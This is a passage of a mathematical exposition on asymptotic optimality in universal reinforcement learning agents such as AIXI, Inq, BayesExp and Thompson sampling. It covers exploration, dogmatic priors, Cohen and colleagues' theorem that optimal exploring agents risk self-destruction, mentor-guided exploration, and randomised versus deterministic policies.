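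Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the up/down environments without a lock. Steps are numbered from 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. Up always gives a reward of 1/2. In environment $\nu_i$, down gives 0 before step $i$ and 1 from step $i$ onwards, and in $\nu_\infty$ it always gives 0. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to $\nu_\infty$ and $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each $\nu_i$, so $\nu_0$ has probability 1/4.

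An agent that always plays up has a value of 0.5. If it tries down at step 0, and goes back to up for good when the trial fails, its expected value is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.5875 .$$

So a Bayes-optimal agent explores early in its life. Now suppose the agent tries down at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every version that has already started, and leaves 102/103 of its belief on $\nu_\infty$ and 1/103 on all later versions together. While the agent plays up it learns nothing more, so these figures stay the same however long it waits. A further trial costs it a step of reward in $\nu_\infty$ and can bring at most 1 in the other versions, so its value is at most

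$$\frac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \frac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455 ,$$

compared with 0.5 for never trying again. The agent stops for good.

Cohen and colleagues do not work out the Bayes-optimal policy, but we can calculate when it stops exploring. A single trial is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 1/11, since a success gains 0.5 and a failure loses 0.05. After a failure at step $s$, the agent's total belief in later versions is $1/(s+3)$. This is at most 1/11 from step 8 onwards, so a failed trial at step 8 or later is always the last one. The corresponding step is 98 if $\gamma$ is 0.99 and 998 if $\gamma$ is 0.999, so a more patient agent explores for longer but still stops.

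If the reward becomes available after the last trial, the agent stays 1/2 below the optimum for ever. Even allowing for this risk, after a failure at step 100 the agent expects another trial to gain at most 0.005 on average and lose about 0.05. Strong asymptotic optimality requires it to accept such bets infinitely often, at worse odds each time.

In some problems, too, a patient Bayesian loses almost nothing. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) proves this for bandits whose levers have finitely many outcomes. Under an assumption stated there, the expected payoff of every Bayes-optimal policy approaches that of an agent who knows the best lever as the discount factor tends to one. The convergence is uniform, so no choice of odds for the levers can delay it indefinitely. But a bandit's odds stay fixed, so what the agent learns from early pulls remains true. In the example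 above, by contrast, a failed trial at step 100 gives no information about what down will do in $\nu_{101}$.

### Orseau's result holds for every fixed prior

The figure of 1/11 depends on the discount factor, and the step at which the agent stops exploring depends on both the discount factor and the prior. A more generous prior would not make the agent explore enough, because no Bayes-optimal agent with a fixed prior is weakly asymptotically optimal. Orseau proved this in 2010, refuting Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal.

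The proof relies on the "good enough effect", which makes a Bayesian agent give up long unrewarded detours when it has a safe action with reward 1/2. However low a prior probability the agent assigns to the true environment, there is a step $t_0$ after which it takes no more detours, so it misses any reward that detours bring only after $t_0$.

A different prior changes $t_0$ but cannot remove it. Orseau (2013) returned to the problem in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*, which considers agents whose horizon is a computable function.

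AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal doesn't contradict the claim that it has the highest expected reward. Expected reward is an average over environments, weighted by the prior, whereas asymptotic optimality must hold in each environment, including those to which the agent assigns a probability of one in a billion. Someone who accepts the prior therefore has no reason to sacrifice expected reward for asymptotic optimality.

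### Priors that forbid exploration

The difficult part is accepting the prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter construct "dogmatic" priors that make AIXI follow almost any policy we choose.

Take any computable policy $\pi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary AIXI mixture of all computable environments. Now define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever deviates, $\nu$ sends it to hell, with a reward of 0 for ever. The dogmatic prior gives $\nu$ a weight of $1/2$ and $\xi$ a weight of $\varepsilon/2$. Both make the same predictions for an agent that obeys, so its relative belief in them never changes. It always assigns hell a probability of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ if it deviates, and the best it can hope for from deviating is

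$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 \;<\; \varepsilon .$$

The agent follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the policy of always playing up, a deviation is worth at most 0.091. In the up/down environments, an agent with this prior would keep playing up for a reward of 1/2 per step and might never make a single trial.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and its dogma is a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI then averages 1/3 per bit for ever, although random guessing would average 1/2. Leike and Hutter also prove that AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible expected reward, as measured by any ordinary prior. Only agents that value nothing beyond their next reward are immune, because going to hell would reduce only their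 later rewards.

These priors are hard to exclude as unnatural. AIXI's prior depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, the programming language in which it measures the length of programs. We could require this language to have short translations to and from a standard one, but a dogmatic machine can meet that requirement. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, running programs for the standard machine on the dogmatic one takes only 7 extra bits. The translation in the other direction has to include a description of $\pi$, which is short if $\pi$ is simple. Leike and Hutter add that this requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

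A commenter in the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* gives the Bayesian answer that an agent with a good prior explores as much as it should without being forced to. With a bad prior, a period of forced exploration may not be enough, because the prior may favour environments whose distinctive behaviour appears only afterwards. A hell that punishes deviations from step one million onwards could not be ruled out by any shorter training period. *From AGI to ASI* treats the choice of machine as a practical issue and suggests collecting as much data as possible from relevant sources. That can help against a dogma if the data include cases in which someone deviated and came to no harm, which an agent's own obedient history does not.

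So it is reasonable to stop exploring only if the prior is reasonable. Leike and Hutter recommend an extra exploration component, which would make AIXI with a dogmatic prior eventually deviate from the policy that prior favours and discover that nothing bad happens. If the threat is real, however, the agent loses everything by deviating. They object to BayesExp because it has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

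### Why an optimal agent has to try everything

An agent that avoids an apparent danger may never find out whether it is real. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes an environment in which AIXI keeps believing that some actions might kill it, because it never takes them. It could become sure that they are harmless only by taking them and surviving. By contrast, an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, as Leike and colleagues put it, because they might contain hidden treasure.

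Cohen and colleagues turned this remark into a theorem in 2020. They assume that the agent does not approach perfect reward, which they call the No Heaven Assumption. Formally, with probability 1, the agent's value in the true environment $\mu$ eventually stays below some number less than 1.

The "Try Everything" lemma applies to any kind of situation that a program can recognise, such as "the light is on", and any computable plan of $m$ steps. If the situation recurs infinitely often, then with probability 1 a strongly asymptotically optimal agent carries out the plan from that situation infinitely often.

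To see why, suppose the plan is a single action and there is a positive probability that the agent takes it in the situation exactly $n$ times. Let $\nu$ be the environment that behaves like $\mu$ until the agent takes the action there for the $(n+1)$th time, and gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. $\nu$ is computable because a program for it needs only a program for $\mu$, a way to recognise the situation, and the number $n$.

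In $\nu$, the optimal value is 1 each time the situation recurs, since one action would take the agent to heaven. The agent's value includes its chance of taking that action by accident. If this chance kept returning to some fixed positive level, the agent would eventually take the action. If it never does, the chance must go to zero, and the agent's value in $\nu$ becomes no better than its value in $\mu$, which stays below 1. The gap between the optimal value and the agent's value therefore keeps returning to some fixed positive size, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality.

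The argument extends to longer plans by induction on their length. If the agent carries out the first $m-1$ steps infinitely often but the whole plan only finitely often, then in the corresponding version of $\nu$ it is one action away from heaven infinitely often, which leads to the same contradiction.

The construction resembles the impossibility proof for deterministic policies, but this lemma also covers randomised ones. Because it applies to every computable plan, a strongly optimal agent in $\mu$ must play a thousand downs in a row infinitely often, even though three in a row are enough to unlock the reward in the up/down environments with $\gamma = 0.9$.

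### Destruction or incapacity

Some plans are fatal. Cohen and colleagues call an event accessible infinitely often if there is a recognisable situation that keeps recurring, and a computable plan of some fixed length that would bring the event about from there with at least some fixed probability $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent carries out that plan infinitely often. Each separate attempt multiplies the chance that the event has not yet happened by at most $1-\varepsilon$, so after $n$ attempts it is at most

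$$(1-\varepsilon)^n ,$$

which goes to zero. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, fewer than 1% of agents escape the event for 459 attempts.

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any event, a strongly optimal agent in an environment without heaven either makes the event happen or reaches a point after which the event is no longer accessible. One such event is the agent's own destruction. They leave "destruction" undefined; it could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's observations no longer depend on its actions. Their proof works for any definition, including whatever a particular person would recognise as the agent's destruction.

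They call an agent incapacitated if it has lost the ability to destroy itself. The word would be odd for a chess program, which could never destroy itself, but it makes more sense for an agent in the physical world, where almost any tool can do harm. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he could not settle the question and might be missing something enormous, but he thought it unlikely and never jumped, whereas an asymptotically optimal agent would have to.

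Traps can make exploration fail even when an agent isn't trying to maximise reward. *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025) studies agents that have a limited number of steps to learn how an environment, such as a maze, responds to their actions. If the maze has a trapping state, an agent that explores every part of it eventually gets caught, most likely before it has learned the rest of the maze. The paper therefore looks for policies that avoid certain states at certain times.

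For weakly optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker theorem, which requires the opportunity to recur in a positive share of all steps. If the agent can destroy itself only when a light comes on at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, strong optimality requires it to take the opportunity eventually, but weak optimality does not. A similar argument applies to Thompson sampling when the opportunity is always present. If the agent had a positive probability of giving up some plan for good, the expected gap in the corresponding $\nu$ could not go to zero.

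### How much the theorem assumes

The No Heaven Assumption fails in some ordinary tasks. In the environment that rewards the agent for correctly answering "prime" or "composite", an agent that always answers correctly earns a reward of 1 at every step, and a strongly optimal agent that has reached that level may stop trying anything else. But the existing agents Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling try everything whether or not they can reach heaven, according to Cohen and colleagues. They suggest that designers could give an agent near-maximal reward for ever so that it could stop exploring, but this basically amounts to freezing its policy.

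A second assumption is that the class of environments is large. The proof relies on an environment in which the next repetition of a useless or dangerous action brings perfect reward for ever. A person who is nearly certain that the laws of nature will not change tomorrow has little reason to test that possibility. But an agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment must test it, however unlikely it is and however strong the evidence against it. The theorem is therefore as much an argument against demanding asymptotic optimality in so large a class as it is against exploration.

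An event can also become "inaccessible" for reasons unrelated to real incapacity, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent finds ways to make each dangerous experiment safer than the last, with risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Its chance of surviving them all is 1/2. If it survives, its destruction counts as inaccessible because the risk eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon$, even though the agent has lost no abilities.

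Finally, the theorem doesn't specify how soon an agent will come to harm. That depends on the agent's exploration rule and its environment, and asymptotic optimality alone determines neither. The Thompson sampling agent that last tested down at step 1,000 had an even chance of testing it again by about step 35,000. If every test carried a 1% risk of destruction, and each took 35 times as long to arrive as the one before, the agent would reach an even chance of destruction only after more than $10^{100}$ steps. Inq would be in danger much sooner, since it was still exploring about 27% of the time at step 10,000.

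### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues conclude that agents should not explore dangerous environments on their own. Given their theorem, they consider it reasonable that AIXI stops exploring, but whether it stops in time depends on its prior. They propose Mentee, an agent that explores by letting a mentor choose the action. It does this with a probability adapted from Inq's rule, and otherwise takes the Bayes-optimal action.

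Mentee starts with a prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. It updates the prior over policies only when the mentor acts. If that prior includes the mentor's true policy and both priors have finite entropy, the probability of exploring goes to zero with probability 1, as it does for Inq. For agents with a bounded horizon, any amount by which the mentor's value exceeds Mentee's also goes to zero with probability 1.

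Following the mentor eventually teaches Mentee nothing new, so it predicts the results of the mentor's policy $\pi^h$ correctly. It also learns to predict the results of its own policy $\pi^M$, which approaches the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*$. In the limit,

$$V^{\pi^M}_{\mu} \approx V^{\pi^*}_{\xi} \;\ge\; V^{\pi^h}_{\xi} \approx V^{\pi^h}_{\mu} .$$

The inequality holds because no policy is better than $\pi^*$ under the agent's own beliefs. If the mentor were doing better, Mentee would learn this and change its behaviour.

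Always deferring to the mentor would also match the mentor's value, but Mentee could then never outperform the mentor and would take up all of its time. However, Mentee may miss what its mentor never tries. In the up/down environments, a mentor who always plays up guarantees Mentee a value of only 1/2, even when a better reward is available.

The guarantee also doesn't rule out accidents. It compares Mentee with the mentor taking over from the position Mentee has reached, so an agent already in a trap satisfies it easily. Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor. Mentee's other actions could still lead to disaster if it generalises badly from what it has seen. They think a supervisor who could recognise and block every dangerous action would be a better solution. Mentee is for cases where the mentor avoids danger without being able to recognise it,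 for example because the fatal sequences of actions are too complicated and unfamiliar for the mentor ever to take.

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Vanessa Kosoy obtained a stronger guarantee for a smaller class of environments, those that are fully observable and have finitely many states. If the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action, the agent's regret stays finite. The agent takes an action in a given state only after it has seen the mentor take it there. In a general environment the same state may never recur, so Mentee cannot use this rule.

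Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. The settings were the same as in the Inq experiments, except that the agents planned with 1,200 simulated futures instead of 600. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start, and each tile had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step after the agent entered it. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee began with a uniform prior over $15^{100}$ mentor policies, one for each way of choosing a non-empty set of permitted directions on every tile.

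Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee called on the mentor in 6.7% of steps, give or take 2.5 percentage points. Other random seeds gave similar results.

The comparison favours Mentee, because only Mentee had access to someone who knew where the traps were. An agent that walks straight to a dispenser five moves away crosses four other tiles. If each has a 20% chance of being a trap, the agent has only a 41% chance of avoiding them all, so agents without a guide unsurprisingly did badly. Beating a mentor who wanders at random is also easy, though it does show that Mentee can outperform the policy it learns from.

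The experiment also left out an agent that declines to explore, which would be the natural comparison. All the learning agents initially gave each tile at least a 25% chance of being a trap. Because a trap means a loss of 30 per step and a safe tile a gain of at most 1, a Bayes-optimal agent with an exact planner would not enter an unknown tile. It would earn nothing, which is far better than −30 per step. Mentee's advantage over such an agent is that it can learn from the mentor which tiles are safe and then collect the reward.

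### Environments where mistakes can be undone

Defenders of endless exploration can reply that this argument applies only to environments with traps. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the agent can recover from any mistake. The recoverability condition of Leike and colleagues plays a similar role in general environments. Where such a condition holds, an agent can keep exploring and lose reward only temporarily.

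The assumption also helps the other side, however. Leike gives a proof that a Bayes-optimal agent needs no extra exploration in ergodic processes with finitely many states, if its horizon keeps growing. Suppose that for each step $t$ there is some policy $\pi_t$ that would do nearly optimally from then on in every environment of the class. The Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*_\xi$ has the smallest average gap under the agent's beliefs, and the true environment contributes one term to that average, so

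$$w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\left(V^{*}_{\mu} - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_{\mu}\right) \;\le\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\left(V^{*}_{\nu} - V^{\pi_t}_{\nu}\right).$$

The belief in $\mu$ does not go to zero, so if the right-hand side does, the gap on the left must too. In an ergodic process, $\pi_t$ can explore everything from scratch at step $t$ and then act on what it finds. If the agent's horizon grows, this exploration takes up a vanishing share of the remaining weight. The Bayes-optimal agent is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in ergodic processes, whatever its prior.

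The argument fails when the horizon is bounded. The agent then loses a fixed share of the value each time it explores from scratch, and a dogmatic prior can keep it in a poor routine for ever. An agent in a safe environment therefore most needs an extra exploration rule under geometric discounting, which gives a bounded horizon.

Cohen and colleagues accept the theorems about ergodic environments but doubt how relevant they are to dangerous ones. An algorithm that assumes Gaussian noise often does only slightly worse when the real noise is different, but one that assumes every mistake is reversible may fail catastrophically when one is not, because it ignores the possibility of catastrophic failure. Agents with good regret guarantees in ergodic processes were already well known to fall into traps where traps exist. The 2020 theorem extends this warning to asymptotic optimality, a much weaker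 standard.

Some methods try to keep the agent inside the safe region by allowing only actions from which it can probably return. An agent that does this reliably has to leave some things untried for ever, so if its destruction remains accessible, it cannot be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments without heaven. Cohen and colleagues know of no guarantee for general environments that is stronger than matching a mentor and does not lead to destruction or incapacity, and they suggest looking for one.

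They also point out that people deliberately create ergodic environments. Parents, for example, spend years arranging a child's world so that the child can explore it and recover from nearly any mistake. Parents accept the risk of a broken arm but not of a broken neck. By the time this protection ends, the child should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

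## Does randomising change the behaviour or only how it is valued?

In $\mu$, both Inq and the deterministic policy that tests down at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on keep playing full blocks of downs forever, but only Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal. Value is an average over coin tosses that the agent has not yet made, so we may suspect that randomising leaves the mistakes in place and only changes how we score them.

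### Two agents with about the same number of errors

In the two-lever example from Leike and colleagues, the agent pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It loses 20 units of reward in the first million steps and 30 in the first billion, so its regret grows only logarithmically with time. But at each of those steps, however late, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value is at least $1-\gamma$, or 0.1 for $\gamma = 0.9$.

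Compare a second agent that pulls the bad lever with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, independently each time. It makes slightly fewer errors, on average about 14 in the first million steps and 21 in the first billion. Its gap at step $t$ is

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{\gamma^{k}}{t+k} \;\le\; \frac1t .$$

At step 524,288, which is a power of two, the first agent's gap is 0.1 and the second agent's is about 0.000002.

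To see where the difference comes from, we need to separate the value from what Kim and Lee call the return, the discounted reward that the agent actually goes on to collect:

$$R_t = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k.$$

The value is the expected return $R_t$ given the history. For the first agent, the value and the return are equal. The second agent pulls the bad lever infinitely often with probability 1, and each time its return is at most 0.9, just like the first agent's. But its value immediately before a late pull is still almost 1, because the pull was so unlikely.

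### Fixing the coin flips in advance

We can turn any randomised policy into a deterministic one without changing how the agent behaves. Let $\pi$ be a strongly optimal randomised policy with two actions, up and down, and assume geometric discounting. Before the first step, the agent draws an infinite list $u = u_1, u_2, u_3, \ldots$ of independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. At step $t$ it plays down if $u_t$ is at most $\pi(\text{down} \mid h_{<t})$, and up otherwise. Its actions have the same probabilities as if it had randomised at each step. But once the list is drawn, the history determines every action, so the agent is following a deterministic policy, $\pi_u$.

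Lattimore and Hutter's theorem applies to $\pi_u$ for every list $u$, so each $\pi_u$ fails in some deterministic computable environment, although $\pi$ succeeds in all such environments with probability 1.

In at least one computable environment, a positive share of the lists give deterministic policies that fail, even though $\pi$ is strongly optimal there. There are only countably many computable environments, so if the lists whose policies fail in each one had probability zero, the lists whose policies fail in any of them would also have probability zero. Almost every list would then give a deterministic policy that never fails, which is impossible because every deterministic policy fails in some computable environment. The failures therefore can't be spread across environments so that only a negligible share of the lists fail in each.

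The explanation is that we are measuring the same behaviour in two ways. In a deterministic environment, the list settles the agent's whole future, so the value of $\pi_u$ is simply the return. The two claims are therefore

$$\pi \text{ is strongly optimal:}\quad V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - \mathbb{E}[R_t \mid h_{<t}] \to 0, \qquad\quad \pi_u \text{ is strongly optimal:}\quad V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - R_t \to 0 .$$

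A randomised policy's value can converge to the optimal value in every deterministic computable environment, but no policy, randomised or not, can guarantee that its return will do so in all of them. The stronger bound for deterministic policies also carries over to the returns of randomised ones, so no policy can guarantee that the gap between the optimal value and its return ends up below any fixed number smaller than 1/2. AIQI's guarantee of a final gap of at most 0.1, for instance, applies to its value, not its return.

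Nobody appears to have published this argument in full, though its parts are familiar. Leike comes closest by remarking that the theorem also rules out optimality in mean for deterministic policies. So a Thompson sampling agent loses its optimality in mean if we fix its random draws.

### How far the return falls

With probability 1, $\pi_u$ fails even in the simple environment $\mu$, where up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives 0.

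Take first the agent that explores with probability $t^{-1/3}$. Its value in $\mu$ converges to 1/2, but it completes another block of three downs, on average, each time its age grows by a factor of about 2.7. At the start of every such block its return is at most

$$\tfrac12 \times 0.9^{3} \approx 0.36 .$$

The return of a policy that is strongly optimal in all computable environments sometimes drops even lower. By the "Try Everything" lemma, the policy plays runs of $m$ downs infinitely often for every $m$, and its return at the start of such a run is at most $\gamma^m/2$. This bound is 0.049 for 22 downs and 0.005 for 44. The return therefore comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, even though the value converges to 1/2.

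The deterministic policy that tests at powers of ten never has such a bad stretch. Its gap in $\mu$ is about 0.14 at the start of each test and smaller at other times. If we judged the policies by their worst late returns in $\mu$, this policy would beat every strongly optimal one.

### Meeting a definition without removing the mistakes

One reading of these results is that randomising satisfies a definition and achieves little else. The agent still makes infinitely many mistakes, and each one, when it happens, loses as much reward as it would for a deterministic agent. Someone who runs the agent once gets the return from that run, not the average over all possible runs.

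Earlier work gives this reading some support. Lattimore and Hutter define value as the return. If we apply this definition to each run of a randomised policy separately, the fixed-flips argument extends their theorem to every policy, and their statement that "no agent" can meet the strong standard needs no restriction. Leike also says in his thesis that an asymptotically optimal agent must make bad mistakes infinitely often, where a bad mistake is an action that leads to a large gap in value. Inq is a counterexample if we measure the gap by value, but if we measure it by return, every strongly optimal policy makes such mistakes infinitely often in $\mu$.

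Whether an agent meets the standard can also depend on whether a random number arrives just before or just after we evaluate it, which seems irrelevant. If an agent takes its random numbers from a noisy camera instead of an internal coin, the numbers are observations, so the history before each down already contains the number that triggers it. In a version of $\mu$ with such a camera, the gap is at least 0.05 at every down, so an agent that explores for ever is not strongly optimal. An agent with an internal coin could produce ups, downs and rewards with the same probabilities and meet the standard.

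But the return cannot replace the value, because it also depends on chance in the environment. In the two-armed example from Cohen and colleagues, the better arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows this and always pulls the better arm has a value of 2/3. It will still get ten zeros in a row infinitely often, and its return at the start of each such run is at most 0.35, so even the optimal policy would fail if it were judged by its return.

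We could avoid this by averaging over the environment's chance events and holding only the agent's own tosses fixed. That gives a consistent measure, but we would need a reason to treat the two kinds of chance differently. One possible reason is that the agent chose to toss a coin.

### Losses that nobody can foresee

On the other reading, the expectation is the right measure because an agent or its designer can assess it beforehand. The agent can't know the result of the toss when it chooses its action probabilities at step $t$. A one-in-a-million chance of losing 0.14 is then a very small expected loss, however the toss comes out.

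Strong asymptotic optimality can be described by how much an overseer could gain by stepping in. The overseer knows the true environment, reads the history as it grows, and may hand control to the optimal policy for good at one moment after step $n$. The gain is the gap at that moment. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal exactly when, in every environment, the most the overseer can gain on average goes to zero as $n$ grows, whatever rule is used to choose the moment. If the policy is strongly optimal, the largest gap after step $n$ goes to zero, so the average gain does too. If it is not, then in some environment the gap keeps exceeding some $\varepsilon > 0$ with some probability $q > 0$, and the overseer can wait until it does and gain at least $\varepsilon q$ on average, however large $n$ is.

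In $\mu$, an overseer of the policy that tests at powers of ten can step in just before step one billion and gain 0.14. With Thompson sampling in 22-step blocks, the overseer has to wait for the first down of a block, and then gains 0.445. With the agent that explores at rate $t^{-1/3}$, no rule for stepping in after step one million gains more than 0.005. The camera matters because an overseer who sees the number before the agent acts on it can prevent the mistake, which is impossible when the agent tosses a coin as it acts.

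Optimality in mean corresponds to a test by an overseer who must choose in advance which time step to check. This is why Thompson sampling can be optimal in mean without being strongly asymptotically optimal.

Another argument for randomising is that no environment can be designed to target mistakes whose timing is unpredictable. Suppose that pulling the bad lever on a step whose number is a power of two wipes out all reward for that step and the next nine. An agent that pulls it at exactly those steps loses 175 units of reward in the first million steps. An agent that pulls it with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ has an expected loss of at most about 32, because on average only two of its bad pulls ever fall on a power of two.

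This is a real difference in behaviour, but it doesn't show which measure is right. A fixed list of random numbers gives the same protection, because for almost every list only finitely many of the bad pulls fall on powers of two, and no program for an environment can contain the whole list. Yet the policy with the fixed list is deterministic and still fails the strong standard in $\mu$, an environment that has nothing to do with the timing of the policy's mistakes. Since unpredictability only protects the agent from environments that would punish a known schedule, the case for taking the expectation before the toss has to rest on what the agent and its designer can know then.

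### What separates strong from weak optimality

Lattimore and Hutter distinguish the two standards by whether exploration must eventually stop. This criterion no longer separates them once we allow randomised policies, because both kinds of agent explore for ever in $\mu$.

The choice between value and return matters only for the strong standard. Given the history, the expected return equals the value, so the expected gap at any step is the same whichever measure we use. If the agent's horizon is bounded, the long-run average gap also has the same limit, because the differences between return and value at widely separated steps are almost uncorrelated, so their average goes to zero with probability 1.

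For agents with a bounded horizon in deterministic computable environments, the position is as follows:

| Standard | Gap measured by value | Gap measured by return |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Inq meets it | no policy can meet it |
| In mean | Inq and Thompson sampling meet it | the same condition |
| Weak | Inq and BayesExp meet it | the same condition |

In Cohen and colleagues' example with two arms, we can check the weak standard by counting how often the agent pulls the better arm and seeing whether that share of pulls approaches 1. The strong standard is a condition on the probability of pulling the better arm, which the record of a single run doesn't show directly.

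It also follows that for almost every list $u$, the fixed-flips version of Inq is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Running Inq amounts to drawing one of these deterministic policies at random. Almost all of them are weakly optimal and none is strongly optimal, but the random draw as a whole is strongly optimal.

Someone who cares only about returns should therefore not rank a strongly optimal agent above a weakly optimal one on that ground alone. How often the agents make mistakes and how much reward they lose by them matter more, and the weakly optimal agent may do better on both. In the first million steps of $\mu$, the exploring policy of Lattimore and Hutter loses about 24 units of reward. The agent that explores at rate $t^{-1/3}$ loses about 7,500 for a similar number of tests, and the version that is more likely to continue a block than to start one loses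 about 500. Someone who accepts the expectation as the right measure can accept the extra loss in return for an agent that is never committed to a plan that loses a lot of reward.

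## What randomness cannot buy

Inq meets the strong standard if its horizon is bounded and it has unlimited computing power. It is less clear what randomness can do for an agent whose horizon grows as it ages. An agent that has to run on a computer cannot meet any of the three standards in all computable environments, even with randomness.

### Tests as long as the agent's life so far

In part 3 of Theorem 8, Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy, computable or not, is even weakly asymptotically optimal under quadratic discounting, where the weights are $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$. Each weight equals $1/k - 1/(k+1)$, so the weights from step $t$ onward sum to $\Gamma_t = 1/t$, and the first $t$ of them make up exactly half of that sum.

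They use a milder version of the up/down environments. In $\hat\mu$, up gives a reward of 1/2 and down gives 1/4. A long block is a run of downs from some step $s$ through step $2s-1$, so it lasts as long as the agent has already lived.

Suppose a deterministic policy plays infinitely many long blocks in $\hat\mu$. At step $t$ of a block that began at $s$, the rest of the block carries a share $1 - t/(2s)$ of the remaining weight, and each down costs 1/4, so

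$$V^{*}_{\hat\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\hat\mu}(h_{<t}) \;\ge\; \frac14\left(1-\frac{t}{2s}\right).$$

In the first half of the block, this gap is at least 1/16. Those $s/2$ steps make up a quarter of all steps up to the end of the block, so the average gap at that point is at least 1/64. If we also count the other steps, including those before the block, it is about 1/16. The average gap reaches this level again at the end of every long block, so the policy is not weakly optimal in $\hat\mu$.

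A weakly optimal policy therefore plays only finitely many long blocks in $\hat\mu$. Let $T$ be a step after the last one begins. The environment $\hat\nu$ is the same as $\hat\mu$ until the agent completes a long block that began at step $T$ or later, and from then on down gives 1. (The printed definition swaps two of the rewards, but the calculation that follows it shows what Lattimore and Hutter meant.) The policy never completes such a block and never earns more than 1/2 per step. Playing only down from any step $t \ge T$ is worth at least

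$$\frac12\cdot\frac14+\frac12\cdot 1 = \frac58 .$$

The gap is at least 1/8 at every step from $T$ onwards, and so is its long-run average. This works only if down gives a reward above 0 in $\hat\mu$. If the reward were 0, the long test would use up half the weight, and always playing down would have a value of only 1/2, the same as always playing up.

Making the tests rarer does not help. A policy that plays long blocks only at steps one thousand, one million, one billion and so on still has an average gap of about 1/16 at steps two million and two billion. With $\gamma = 0.9$, by contrast, a test of three downs noticeably lowers the value only at the few dozen steps around it, no matter how late the test comes.

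Lattimore and Hutter expected the result to extend to other computable discount functions whose horizons grow at least in proportion to time, but thought the proof would be messy. Lattimore's thesis supplied a general version. As Leike states it, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal in all computable environments unless the horizon grows more slowly than time. So no such policy exists for any discount function of the form $k^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$. Leike and Hutter (2015) note in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that this slower growth is also sufficient, because BayesExp is then weakly optimal.

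Removing the discount function would not solve the problem either. One could instead consider only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and have the agent maximise the undiscounted sum of rewards. According to Lattimore and Hutter, all their negative results still hold under this change, but their positive result does not.

### How far ahead each agent can look

The agents differ a good deal in the horizons they can handle:

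| Agent | What it achieves | Condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Inq | strong optimality | bounded |
| AIQI | a final gap of at most $\varepsilon$ | geometric discounting |
| Exploring policy of Lattimore and Hutter | weak optimality in deterministic environments | geometric discounting; they expect logarithmic growth to work too |
| BayesExp | weak optimality | grows more slowly than time and never shrinks |
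| Thompson sampling | optimality in mean | none |
| Bayes-optimal agent | strong optimality, but only in ergodic Markov decision processes with finitely many states | must grow without limit |

For BayesExp, $H_t(1-\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ must grow more slowly than $t$. With the subgeometric weights, the threshold $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/4}$ works because the ratio grows like $t^{3/4}\ln t$. With quadratic weights, no threshold works because the horizon $H_t(1-\varepsilon_t)$ alone is about $t/\varepsilon_t$.

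Thompson sampling needs no such condition, as Leike and colleagues point out when they compare it with BayesExp. Their proof relies on a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins that covers the whole infinite future at once, so it doesn't matter how much of that future the agent takes into account.

Optimality in mean still permits such a far-sighted agent long stretches of poor play. Under quadratic discounting, a Thompson sampling agent with $\varepsilon_t = 0.1$ follows each draw for nine times as many steps as it has already taken. Suppose it is in $\hat\mu$ and at step $t$ draws an untested version of $\hat\nu$ whose reward should already be available. It plays down until step $10t$, and its average gap is then at least 0.1. The chance of such a draw does not vanish between tests, so with probability 1 this happens infinitely often. Smaller values of $\varepsilon_t$ make the blocks longer and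 push the average gap towards 1/8.

This example, which is not in the paper by Leike and colleagues, shows that Thompson sampling is not weakly optimal under quadratic discounting. It answers the question they left open, at least for that discounting.

### Inq with a growing horizon

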